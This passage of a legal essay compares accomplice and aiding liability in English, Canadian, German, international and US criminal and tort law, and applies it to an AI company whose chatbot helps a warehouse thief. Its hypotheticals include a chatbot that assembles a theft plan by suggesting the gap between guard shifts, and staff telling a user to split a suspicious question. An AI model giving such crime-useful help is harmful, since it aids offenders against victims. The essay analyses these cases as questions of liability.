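A person who knows or believes that the crime might take place in England or Wales can be guilty under the Act wherever he was at the time, so being in San Francisco would not by itself protect an employee. Under sections 44 and 45, the maximum penalty is the same as for the crime the helper had in mind, which for murder is life imprisonment. New York also treats facilitation as a separate offence, but makes it a lesser one.

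The drafting seems to be widely disliked. Parliament's Justice Committee called the offences "tortuous" in its *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013), echoing the Court of Appeal.

### Ordinary complicity in England

If the principal commits the crime, English prosecutors can also charge the helper as an accessory under the older law, which Parliament left in place. That law has generally been harder on indifferent suppliers than Learned Hand was.

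In the leading case, *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a clerk at the Board's weighbridge told a driver that his coal lorry was overloaded, then gave him the ticket he needed and let him drive away. Taking an overloaded lorry on the road was an offence. The Board was convicted of aiding and abetting it and lost its appeal, even though the clerk had nothing to gain from the extra weight and there was no sign that he wanted the driver to break the law.

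Mr Justice Devlin explained the result with almost the same example that Judge Parker had used in *Backun*. A man who sells a gun for a murder may be "indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and interested only in his profit, but he can still be an accessory. Devlin's seller must know what the gun is for and intend to aid, but he need not want the murder to succeed. The US Supreme Court left open in *Rosemond* whether such a seller is liable.

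The case resembles an AI company's position more closely than most gun examples do, because the defendant was a large organisation held liable for what one clerk knew. But the clerk also acted, by handing over the ticket. In Mr Justice Slade's view, merely standing by makes someone an accessory only if he is present at the crime and has the power to control the offender. An employee who reads a log and does nothing could try to rely on this. The prosecutor would reply that the company was not standing by, since its chatbot kept answering.

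English judges later erred in the other direction by extending liability too far. From 1985, someone who joined another person in committing one crime was also guilty of a second crime that person committed, if he had foreseen that it might happen. Ameen Jogee stood outside a house in Leicester, striking a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his friend Mohammed Hirsi stabbed a man to death inside. The trial judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had taken part in the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause really serious harm.

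In *R v Jogee*, Lords Hughes and Toulson (2016) wrote for a unanimous UK Supreme Court that the law had taken "a wrong turn". An accessory must intend to encourage or assist the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. Foreseeing that someone might commit the crime is evidence of that intention, sometimes strong evidence, but does not amount to it. They noted that Parliament had drawn the same distinction in section 44. They also thought it anomalous that an accessory to murder could be guilty with a less culpable state of mind than the killer needed.

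English law still differed from Hand's standard after *Jogee*, because Hughes and Toulson kept intention separate from desire. They said that a supplier who gives someone a weapon, intending to help him commit a crime, can be an accessory even if the supplier has "no further interest in what he does" with it. The recipient in their example has no lawful purpose in having the weapon, so the supplier's intention is easy to infer. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has lawful purposes, so a jury could not infer much about a company's intention from the fact alone that it supplied one.

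A shorter passage in the judgment poses the greatest risk to the employee who understood the warehouse plan. Under it, a person who is aware that a crime is going to be committed and deliberately assists it is guilty, with or without any agreement. He need not know the details. A man who guided a car of terrorists to a country inn was an accessory to the bombing that followed, although he did not know whether they planned to shoot, bomb or burn. But someone who does not know the crucial fact is not guilty. In a 1950 case about a builder who sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum, two of his solicitors escaped conviction because they had never heard about the extra payment. A company whose staff never saw the thief's questions is in roughly the solicitors' position.

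The prosecution does not have to prove that the help made any difference, but the connection between the help and the crime can become too weak to make the helper an accomplice. Hughes and Toulson cite a case from 1672 in which three men rode out to commit highway robbery and one of them left the others at Hounslow. The other two robbed someone three miles further on, and the man who had left was not an accomplice. Questions that a thief asked the year before his theft might have a similarly weak connection with it.

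### Purpose without desire in Canada

Section 21(1)(b) of Canada's Criminal Code makes a person a party to an offence if he acts, or fails to act, "for the purpose of aiding" someone to commit it. The Supreme Court of Canada has read "purpose" to cover the indifferent helper, although the wording looks stricter than English law and an American lawyer would expect it to exclude him.

In *R. v. Hibbert* (1995), a man said he had been forced at gunpoint to bring his friend down to the lobby of a building, where the gunman shot the friend. He plainly did not want this to happen. The court held that "purpose" in section 21(1)(b) means intention, not desire, so his claim of coercion belonged to the separate defence of duress. It used a textbook example to show the problem with reading purpose as desire. A man who lends his car to a friend for a bank robbery in return for $100 could then say that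 his purpose was to make $100 and that he did not care how the robbery turned out.

In *R. v. Briscoe* (2010), which concerned the kidnapping, rape and murder of a thirteen-year-old girl, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a helper must intend to assist the principal and must know that the principal intends to commit the crime, though not exactly how. A person who helps with a murder does not have to share the killer's intention to kill. The trial judge had acquitted Michael Briscoe because the evidence did not prove that he knew his acts would assist the crimes. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not considered wilful blindness, which can substitute for knowledge in Canada too but requires more than failing to ask.

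The Canadian approach is persuasive about the man with the car, who should not escape liability just because he was greedy rather than malicious. It also shows that the word "purpose" does not fully determine the standard. The Model Penal Code's drafters defined it as a "conscious object", while Canadian judges had to interpret the word without a definition, and the two systems reached different answers. Renting someone a house is still not a crime in Canada merely because the tenant secretly stores drugs there, since the landlord neither knows about the drugs nor intends to help.

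In another Canadian case, *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), René Hamilton had sent emails advertising "Top Secret" files for sale. The files included bomb-making instructions, and the emails promoted software for generating valid credit card numbers. Prosecutors charged him with counselling crimes that nobody committed. The Supreme Court held that it was enough if he deliberately encouraged a crime while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk that it would follow. It ordered a new trial on the fraud charge alone, because the trial judge had confused his motive, which was money, with his intent. A form of recklessness is therefore enough for counselling in Canada, but counselling also requires active encouragement, which a chatbot does not give by neutrally explaining how alarms work.

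### Generals, presidents and engineers

International criminal courts try people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The disagreement about purpose and knowledge has been especially sharp in these courts because defendants were often far from the scene and gave help that also had lawful uses.

Under article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an accessory must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Earlier tribunals for particular conflicts, such as the one for the former Yugoslavia, required only knowledge. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) explains that these tribunals held a helper liable if he gave assistance deliberately, knew that it assisted a crime, and the assistance had a substantial effect on that crime. The assistance could be given long before the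 crime and far from where it took place.

Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows that someone could misuse the system but justifies it on national security grounds. The government later uses the flagged data to round up members of one group. On Coco's analysis, the officer's guilt depends on whether the court requires the officer to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. I think even a court that required only knowledge might hesitate to convict if the officer knew only that misuse was possible.

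For about a year, the Yugoslav tribunal also required proof that aid was "specifically directed" at the crimes, at least when the helper was far from them. General Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav Army's general staff, had supplied weapons, ammunition and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, whose soldiers committed atrocities in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. A trial chamber sentenced him to 27 years. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in February 2013 because prosecutors had not shown that his aid was specifically directed at the crimes rather than at the army's general war effort. The judges took the phrase from one of the tribunal's earlier decisions and treated it as part of the definition of aiding and abetting.

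The specific direction requirement addressed a sensible worry that, because anyone who supplies an army in a long war can be fairly sure some of its soldiers will commit crimes, a test of knowledge alone might make criminals of many allied governments. But the requirement also allowed a supplier who knew of a massacre to continue, as long as the same shipments helped with ordinary fighting. In September 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to adopt it and upheld a fifty-year sentence for Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. In January 2014, in *Šainović*, a differently composed Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslav tribunal rejected the requirement as contrary to customary international law, though Perišić remained acquitted.

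A specific direction requirement would have suited AI companies well, because a general-purpose model is not directed at any particular crime. German courts handle such cases through a separate doctrine of neutral contributions. Without either rule, an executive tried under the knowledge test would have to argue about what he knew and how substantial the help was.

The Rome Statute's purpose requirement also gives less protection when a group commits the crime. Under article 25(3)(d), a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose can be liable if he merely knows that the group intends to commit it. Coco thinks this could cover a technology supplier who keeps maintaining an AI system for a client while knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. The purpose requirement therefore protects a supplier to a lone offender but may not protect a supplier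 to a militia. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so the defendant in either case would be an executive or engineer, not the company.

### The rules side by side

A legislature that wants a new offence for AI, such as the one proposed in Florida, has to choose a mental state, a required contribution and a penalty. The existing rules combine these in quite different ways.

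| Rule | Mental state | Required contribution | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York facilitation, article 115 | Belief that one is probably aiding someone who intends a crime | Means or opportunity that in fact aids a crime, usually a felony | Usually much lower than the principal's |
| England, section 44 | Intention to encourage or assist | An act capable of helping; no crime need follow | Same maximum as the intended crime |
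| England, section 45 | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will help | As for section 44 | Same maximum as the expected crime |
| England, section 46 | Belief that at least one of several crimes will happen and that the act will help | As for section 44 | Up to the highest maximum among the listed crimes for which the court convicts |
| English complicity, *Gamble* and *Jogee* | Intention to assist, with knowledge of the facts that make the act criminal; no desire needed | Actual help or encouragement, even if it made no difference; the crime must occur | Same offence as the principal |
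| Canada, section 21(1)(b) | Intention to assist, with knowledge or wilful blindness about the principal's plan; no desire needed | An act or omission that assists | Same offence as the principal |
| Rome Statute, article 25(3)(c) | Purpose of facilitating the crime | Help with a crime or attempted crime; judges have not settled whether it must be substantial | Up to 30 years, or life in the gravest cases; no fixed discount for helpers |
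| Yugoslav and Sierra Leone tribunals | Knowledge that the act assists the crime | Substantial effect on the crime; no specific direction since 2014 | Set case by case, often lower than for principals |

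## When ordinary help counts as assistance

Most of these rules require very little help. In *Rosemond*, the US Supreme Court treated help with one part of a crime as help with all of it, and German courts require about as little. According to a decision summarised in HRRS, an online journal of German criminal case law, any act that furthers the crime in some way is enough, even if it did not cause the crime or helped only with the preparations. HRRS also reports a case in which the helper assisted with repairing a car.

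Most German scholars think the help must be a cause of the crime's result, according to the *Übersicht*, a teaching outline on aiding from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht. The courts have not adopted this stricter requirement. It might benefit the company whose chatbot answered the warehouse thief's question about vans, since he could easily have found out how to hire one without a chatbot.

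Because even a little help counts as assistance, a supplier's guilt depends mainly on what he knew or wanted. He rarely leaves direct evidence of what he wanted, so courts look for clues in the sale itself.

In America, much of the law on suppliers comes from prosecutions for conspiracy, the separate crime of agreeing with someone else to commit an offence. Because the agreement can be unspoken, a supplier who keeps selling to a known criminal may have joined a conspiracy, or may only have carried on with his own business.

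### Sugar, yeast and morphine

In 1937 and 1938, about twenty-two illegal stills were operating within fifty miles of Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged sixty-eight people, including several who had supplied sugar, yeast or cans. Joseph Falcone had bought 8,600 bags of sugar, each weighing 100 pounds, in about six months and sold them to grocers, who resold some of the sugar to distillers. One of those grocers, Alberico, bought over half a million pounds in early 1937. He bought very little after the authorities raided the stills that April, then bought more once the stills restarted. He once refused a distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

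Learned Hand's court, the Second Circuit, reversed the suppliers' convictions in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), even though it assumed they knew where their goods were going. It required a supplier to adopt the criminal venture and "make it his own", a phrase later courts have repeated. In *United States v. Di Re*, the same court wrote that it had uniformly required "a stake in the success of the venture".

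In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the result for a narrower reason. Prosecutors had charged the suppliers with joining a conspiracy among the distillers, not with aiding the distilling itself, and nothing showed that the suppliers knew the distillers were conspiring. The decision therefore protects indifferent suppliers less than it might seem to, and three years later the Court ruled against a drug company.

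Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, supplied Dr John Tate of Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, and he distributed the drug to addicts and dealers.

The company had encouraged these purchases. It offered 50 per cent discounts on narcotics and for some time listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, while many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a supplier. About 27 per cent of 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers. The company stopped listing the largest lots and would not fill an order from Tate for more than 1,000 tablets. But when he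 ordered 1,100 on one form in 1939, it sent him 1,000, advised him to order the rest on another form, and enclosed a red sticker about its discounts.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Direct Sales's conviction for conspiring with Tate. Justice Wiley Rutledge distinguished sugar, which anyone may buy, from morphine, which the law restricts as dangerous. A sudden increase in a customer's orders might at most raise suspicion if the product were sugar, but with morphine it might prove that the seller knew about the crime. Advertising and discounts could bring in new honest customers for sugar, but for morphine they would mainly increase illegal demand. On these facts, Rutledge wrote, "the step from knowledge to intent and agreement may be taken." It didn't matter that nobody from the company had ever met Tate.

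Rutledge added in a footnote that a passive seller might have "a fairly broad latitude of immunity", even if he made regular sales and knew what the buyer was doing, so long as he did not stimulate the purchases.

Facts about shift changes and alarms are more like sugar than morphine. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen are harder to classify. They can do at least as much harm as morphine, but the law often doesn't restrict who may read them, and Rutledge relied on morphine's legal restrictions as well as its danger. The advice about the second order form has a closer parallel in AI. If an AI company's staff advised a customer to split a suspicious question into smaller ones, prosecutors could use that advice as evidence of intent.

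### The answering service

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California, and some of his customers were prostitutes. In 1965 a policewoman signed up, strongly hinting that she was one too, and later complained to Lauria that she had lost two customers because of his operators. He defended the service and told her that his business was taking messages. After his arrest he told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," and said that he had only nine or ten prostitutes on his books, while a competitor had sixty or seventy.

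Prosecutors charged Lauria with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The trial court threw out the charge, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria's admissions proved that he knew some of his customers were prostitutes, so the judges considered whether he intended to further their prostitution. They looked through older cases for circumstances that allow a jury to infer intent from knowledge.

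A jury can infer that a seller intended to further a crime if he charged an inflated price, because the price gives him a stake in the crime. An English court upheld the conviction of a man who let a room to a prostitute from nine in the evening until two in the morning at a grossly inflated rent. A jury can also infer intent if the goods have no lawful use, as with marked cards sold to a casino or a racing wire that only illegal bookmakers need. The volume of business can support the same inference if one buyer orders far more than he could lawfully use, as Tate did, or if criminals account for a large share of the seller's trade.

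None of this applied to Lauria. There was no evidence that he charged prostitutes more than anyone else or did an unusual amount of business with them. His service also had lawful uses, since nurses and nightclub entertainers need someone to take calls at odd hours too.

The judges allowed a possible exception for serious crimes, where knowledge alone might make a supplier liable. Their examples were someone who keeps running an answering service while knowing that a customer is using it to extort a ransom or distribute heroin, and a seller of petrol who knows that the buyer is making firebombs for terrorism. They held that knowledge alone does not establish intent for misdemeanours, but left open whether it could for every felony.

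This reservation is hard to defend as an inference about intent. A petrol seller who cares only about making the sale may be just as indifferent to a firebombing as to a parking offence, and the judges accepted that "logically" their reasoning could extend to crimes of every kind. They relied instead on a duty to dissociate oneself from crime, which they thought much stronger for felonies. In practice, the reservation makes knowledge enough for liability when the crime is grave. That may well be a sensible policy, but calling the knowledge evidence of intent obscures the fact that the seller is being punished for selling despite what he knew.

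Under *Lauria*, a prosecutor would have little basis for inferring criminal intent from the sale of an ordinary AI subscription, because the price is uniform, the lawful uses are many and presumably only a small fraction of customers use it for crime. In the Daily Journal, the defence specialist Laura Sheppard argues that a chatbot's developers would have a defence like Lauria's even after a killing, because they have no stake in the crime and no desire to aid it. Her argument is persuasive if nobody at the company knew about the plan, but the firebomb example suggests that the defence could fail in California if an employee did know.

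### Neutral contributions in German law

German lawyers call the same problem one of "neutral contributions", meaning help that someone gives in the ordinary course of work. According to a summary in HRRS of a decision by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, no occupation is exempt because almost any act can become part of a crime. Even a lawyer's advice can be criminal assistance. The court therefore assesses each case individually.

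The BGH's *4 StR 482/24* (2025) is a good example. A man, S. C., ran a series of building companies that did not pay all the social security contributions due for their workers. He closed each company in turn, partly to avoid attention, and moved its staff and contracts to a new one. The defendant managed a construction firm that hired these companies as subcontractors, and he knew what S. C. was doing. A court in Münster sentenced the defendant to two years and ten months in prison.

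The BGH first considers whether the help would still make sense to the principal if he committed no offence. If so, the helper has assisted the principal but has not directly assisted his crime.

It also considers what the helper knew. If the helper knows that the principal's conduct aims exclusively at committing a crime, the help loses its "everyday character" and becomes a form of solidarity with the offender. If the helper merely thinks it possible that someone will use his work for a crime, he is normally not guilty, unless he recognised such a high risk that, by helping, he made it his business to support someone evidently inclined to commit the offence.

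Under these principles, only some of the construction manager's conduct counted as assistance. He was entitled to hire the subcontractors, let accommodation for their workers and introduce S. C. to a tax adviser, because S. C. was running a real building business that needed these things. But he also arranged the transfer of contracts from one company to the next and kept misleading records of the hours worked. The BGH held that these were not normal acts for someone in his profession, since they helped S. C. to conceal his crimes. It upheld the finding of guilt on three counts but set aside the fourth because the trial court had described only a general business relationship, not a specific act of help.

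The rule protects helpers more than ordinary German law does. Ordinarily, a helper can be guilty if he sees that a crime is possible and accepts it, a state of mind called conditional intent. But the BGH does not require a helper to want the crime, even when his help is part of his job, whereas Learned Hand would have. In its leading decision on bank staff, from 2000, which HRRS summarises, the BGH held that a helper can have the necessary intent even if he tells the offender that he disapproves.

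A 2025 teaching sheet from the University of Tübingen sets out three objections to the doctrine that neutral help is criminal only when the helper has a particular state of mind: it punishes people for bad attitudes, depends on facts that are difficult to prove, and uses vague criteria. The objection about attitudes seems the weakest, because serving someone a poisoned drink is also innocent or murderous depending on what the waiter knows. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because few people's conduct aims "exclusively" at crime and the court has not said how high a "high" risk must be.

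Some writers would exempt certain occupations altogether. Teaching material from TU Dresden describes an argument that bank employees who make anonymous transfers never aid tax evasion, since the customer alone decides what to put in his later tax return. Such an exemption would give banks certainty, but it would also protect an employee who knew the customer wanted the transfer solely to evade tax.

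Under the BGH's approach, the chatbot's answer about van hire looks neutral because information about vans is useful to many people. But the thief may want it only for the theft. If an employee knows this, the exclusive-purpose rule could make the help criminal, even though the same answer would be harmless if sent to anyone else. An employee who only suspects it is normally not criminally liable.

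### German prosecutors and AI image tools

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyses hypothetical cases in which someone uses an image model to produce child sexual abuse material. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars examined the cases as separate groups and then resolved their disagreements. They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the individual responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user.

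In this analysis, liability for aiding depends heavily on the provider's safety measures. If the provider uses state-of-the-art moderation that reduces the risk to a tolerable level, a case for aiding is unlikely to succeed. Missing or outdated moderation may show that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The safeguards would be assessed at each user request if the model is hosted, or at the time of download if users run it themselves.

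Terms of use that forbid such images do not protect the provider. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think they might even help the prosecution by showing that the provider foresaw the misuse and accepted it. It is reasonable to infer foresight from a written ban, but the ban hardly shows acceptance unless the provider did nothing to enforce it. Intent is somewhat easier to prove if the model's stated purpose includes nudity, and it is clear if the stated purpose is to produce illegal images.

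This approach is hard to reconcile with the BGH's rule on neutral contributions. Under that rule, a helper who only thinks misuse is possible is normally not liable, and the high-risk exception concerns an offender whom the helper can recognise as inclined to crime. A company that releases a model to the public usually has no particular offender in mind. Prosecutors would have to persuade the courts to extend the exception to unknown users, or to hold that releasing an image model without adequate safeguards is not ordinary business.

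The question became urgent in January 2026, when users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok were turning public photographs into revealing images, including images of minors. The University of Passau's study announcement, *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* (2026), states that tech companies can be prosecuted if they tolerate abuse. But German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the defendant would be a company's legal representative. Verfassungsblog's *KI ohne Verantwortung?* (2026) treats the Grok affair as a test of how far criminal law applies to the operators of private platforms, including Musk.

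### Backpage and FedEx

Two American prosecutions involved companies with many lawbreaking customers. Backpage ran a classified advertising website, and many of the ads were for prostitution. The Justice Department seized the site in 2018 and indicted seven people involved in creating and managing it. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified for the government, and three other officers were convicted after a trial. The other prosecution, of FedEx over online pharmacies, ended without a verdict when the government dropped the case in 2016.

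The main charges against the Backpage defendants were under the Travel Act, a federal statute that makes facilitating certain unlawful businesses a crime in its own right. So it was not strictly an accomplice case, but prosecutors had to prove a similar intent. In Just Security, Geltzer and Habenicht compare the two prosecutions by how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them. The same criteria can be applied to a general-purpose chatbot.

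| | Backpage | FedEx | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the help | Staff removed explicit wording from advertisements and coached customers on rewriting them | Carried parcels, without helping pharmacies to evade the authorities | Software fits each answer to what the user has typed |
| Who benefits | Mainly people advertising illegal services | Customers of every kind, who received the same service | Mostly honest users, though some answers may be useful only to criminals |
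| Business strategy | Pursued the market for prostitution advertisements after Craigslist left it | Kept alleged illegal pharmacies as customers despite warnings | Usually the same product and price for everyone |

Backpage had also capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This is hard to explain as mere indifference, since the company was acting to conceal its customers' conduct. FedEx's alleged conduct resembles that of the passive seller in Rutledge's footnote, who keeps selling with knowledge but does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

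The FedEx case may also have collapsed because two federal drug agents, whom the judge had asked to hear from, were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. A company that gets no such instruction has a better argument that it did not intend to help criminals, regardless of how its service worked. An AI company could make the same argument if it had reported a user and the police had not asked it to close the account.

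### When the chatbot tailors its answers

A chatbot's answers vary far more than FedEx's deliveries. The chatbot's developer could still argue that it treats everyone alike, because anyone can buy the same subscription and anyone who typed the thief's words would get a similar reply. But a locksmith who opens any door for anyone who pays also treats his customers alike, and this would not excuse him for knowingly letting a burglar into a house.

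A more useful test is whether an honest customer would have any use for the tailored part of the answer. Suppose the thief says he has forty boxes to move, and the chatbot recommends a size of van. The recommendation is tailored to him, but a family with forty boxes would need the same advice. Now suppose he asks when to arrive. Drawing on his earlier questions, the chatbot suggests the gap between two guards' shifts, when nobody will be watching the loading bay. This question was no more suspicious than the others, but the chatbot has put together the plan he had split across them, and its answer is useful mainly to a thief.

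That answer would be hard to call a neutral contribution. It has little purpose apart from the crime, which is what matters under the BGH's test, and it resembles the coaching that Backpage gave its advertisers. Sheppard notes that chatbots also offer increasingly fine-tuned, unrequested advice, so one could give this answer even if the thief never asked about timing.

The advice would also be damaging if it came from a human supplier. In *Lauria*, the judges thought the case against a supplier was simplest when he had advised the customer on illegal use, because the intent then "comes from the lips of the supplier himself". No one at the company speaks a chatbot's words, so although they can show that the help was no longer ordinary, the prosecutor must still prove what a person knew or intended. At Backpage, employees did the editing and coaching themselves, so the same evidence did much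 to prove both that the help was not ordinary and what the employees knew or intended.

Many chatbots end their answers by offering more help, and a prosecutor might also compare this to the way Direct Sales encouraged Tate's orders. The comparison is weak if the chatbot makes the same offer to everyone, because most of the additional help will be with ordinary tasks such as recipes and homework. It would be much stronger if managers had learned that the chatbot was giving unprompted advice on committing crimes and had kept the feature because it brought in subscribers.

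## Civil liability for helping: substantial assistance, inducement and tailored services

The warehouse owner may want compensation for his stock more than he wants anyone imprisoned. The thief has probably spent the money, so the owner might sue the AI company for helping the thief. Learned Hand assumed in *Peoni* that such a plaintiff would have less to prove in a civil case than a prosecutor would in a criminal one, and formally that is still true. But in four decisions since 2023, the Supreme Court has sided with companies accused of helping others do wrong: three social media firms, seven gun makers, an internet provider and a maker of network equipment.

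### The burglar's bookkeeper

American courts usually begin with section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. Under it, a helper is liable if he knows that another person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. Criminal courts, by contrast, accept almost any help but look for something close to purpose, not just knowledge.

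The leading case on substantial assistance is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In 1980 Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor who had come home and found Welch burgling his house. Halberstam's widow sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for about five years. During that time Welch went out in the evenings and came back with antiques and silver, and he had a furnace in the garage for melting down precious metal. Hamilton typed his letters to buyers, banked their cheques and kept accounts that recorded sales but no purchases. She said she had known nothing about the burglaries, but the trial judge didn't believe her, and the federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the killing.

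Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which covers a later Supreme Court case, lists the appeals court's three requirements. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware, at the time, of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful. And the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted that person's wrongful act. The appeals court weighed six factors to decide whether help was substantial. It took five from the Restatement's commentary and added the sixth, duration.

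| Factor | Linda Hamilton | The company in the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | Burglary for profit, which needs someone to turn loot into money | Theft, which needs some planning, though the thief could have done it alone |
| Amount of help | Little for any one burglary, a good deal over the years | Four answers that he could have found elsewhere |
| Presence at the wrong | Absent | Absent, unless he consulted the chatbot during the theft |
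| Relation to the wrongdoer | Lived with him and shared his wealth | One customer among millions |
| State of mind | Knew that he made his money illegally and helped him continue | Depends on whether anyone read the questions |
| Duration | About five years | Perhaps an afternoon |

The company looks much less involved than Hamilton in almost every respect, but its state of mind could change the result. If an employee recognised the plan and let the chatbot continue, the owner would have a serious argument under section 876(b), since he would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted the theft.

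The court also held Hamilton liable for the killing because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary, though it did not find that she knew Welch would kill anyone. In *Wilson-Bey*, a later criminal case in the same city, the local appeals court refused to let an accomplice be convicted of premeditated murder on that kind of reasoning. So if the warehouse thief injured a guard, a company that had knowingly helped with the theft might have to compensate the guard as well as the owner, even though it could not be convicted of an intentional assault.

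### More knowledge, less help

Courts treat knowledge and assistance as separate requirements but often weigh them together. According to Justia, the weaker the evidence of one, the more evidence courts require of the other.

Suppose a clerk rents a thief a van and does nothing else. Because this is ordinary help, the owner of the stolen goods would need strong proof that the clerk knew what the van was for. If the clerk also painted a delivery firm's name on the van and brought it to the loading bay at three in the morning, the owner could win with much less direct evidence of what the clerk knew, because the clerk gave more help, and help of a kind that makes innocence harder to believe.

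A person who gives detailed help usually understands what it is for, so human helpers who give more assistance tend to have more knowledge. A chatbot, however, can write a thief an excellent schedule while nobody at the company knows that he exists. The Restatement always requires some knowledge, so a plaintiff would misuse the scale by arguing that such good help makes up for the company's lack of knowledge. The scale is more useful to a plaintiff when an employee understood the whole plan but the chatbot's answers were fairly trivial.

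California, where many AI companies are based, is stricter about what the helper must know. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), the trustee of a bankrupt company sued several banks because the company's managers had used them to siphon off its money. He alleged that the banks had ignored many warning signs, including customers who carried cash out in unmarked duffel bags. The California Court of Appeal found these allegations inadequate. To be liable, the banks needed actual knowledge that the managers were stealing from their own company, and knowing only that the managers were doing something wrong was not enough.

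*Casey* gives less protection to a company that does know. The court accepted that ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows that they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. California judges have also written that a helper must consciously decide to take part, but the *Casey* court treated knowledge as the crucial element. The same court set a higher standard for the answering service in *Lauria*, where knowledge alone did not prove intent to further a misdemeanour.

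The warehouse owner could therefore have a good California claim if an employee read and understood the questions, but a poor one if the company only had them in its records. The cases in between are harder. For example, *Casey* does not clearly decide whether an employee's knowledge is specific enough if the employee is sure that a customer is planning a theft but does not know who the victim will be.

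### Twitter and the nightclub attack

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov murdered Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 federal statute that imposes liability on anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress had named *Halberstam* as the framework for such cases.

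The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit members, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the recommendation algorithms had matched ISIS material with the users most likely to be interested in it. According to the family, the companies knew all this but removed too little of the material. The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but did not say how much.

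In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that these allegations were insufficient. He accepted that the family had met the first two *Halberstam* requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some role in its enterprise. But the family had not met the third, which required the companies to have knowingly and substantially assisted the Reina attack, and not only ISIS in general.

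One problem with the family's claim was that nothing connected the platforms to the attack. The family did not allege that Masharipov or ISIS had used them to plan it. The companies also had not treated ISIS differently from other users. Thomas described their relationship with it as arm's length, passive and largely indifferent. In his view, the algorithms did not change this, because they matched all kinds of content with all kinds of users in the same way.

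Thomas also saw the claim as mainly a complaint about inaction. The family could identify no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers once it learned they were using its service for illegal ends. A plaintiff who relies on a failure to act must make a strong showing of both help and guilty knowledge. Otherwise, Thomas reasoned, a telephone company would be liable for its customers' crimes just because it knew about them and did not disconnect the line. The family's theory would also have made the three companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

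He left room for other plaintiffs. A platform might be liable if it deliberately chose to promote a particular terrorist group. A company might also be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous, a point for which he cited *Direct Sales*, the morphine case. Help could also be so pervasive and systematic that the helper is liable for everything the group does, as Hamilton was for Welch's burglaries. Justice Jackson joined the opinion but called the decision "narrow in important respects", according to the law firm Akerman.

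*Taamneh* made the civil test resemble the criminal one much more closely. Lawfare notes that the Court found *Halberstam* a poor fit for the new facts and turned to the criminal law of aiding and abetting. Thomas used Hand's formula from *Peoni* about wanting the wrong to succeed. But he was interpreting a federal terrorism statute, and state courts, which apply their own versions of section 876(b), can follow his reasoning or keep the knowledge test.

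The decision's treatment of general knowledge and ordinary service helps AI companies, but it helps them less when a chatbot has answered the attacker himself. A plaintiff with the chat records could show how the service contributed to the crime, which Alassaf's family could not do. The platforms also did little more than transmit what users had written, with almost no screening before it appeared, whereas a chatbot composes the answer and its provider may have filters that examine each request first. Failing to stop a chatbot from answering is an omission, but the answer itself is hard to describe as one. These differences do not show that the company knew what the user was planning, and a plaintiff would still need evidence of that.

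### What the gun makers knew

In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico alleged that the defendants had more specific knowledge. According to the opinion on FindLaw, American manufacturers sell guns to wholesale distributors, who sell them to shops, which sell them to the public. Mexico claimed that a small minority of shops made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the manufacturers knew which shops these were but kept supplying them to increase their profits.

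It added that the companies had failed to supervise the shops. For example, the companies could have forbidden bulk sales to individual customers or sales at gun shows. It also accused the companies of designing guns to attract the drug cartels. Colt made a pistol called "El Jefe" and another that carried a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

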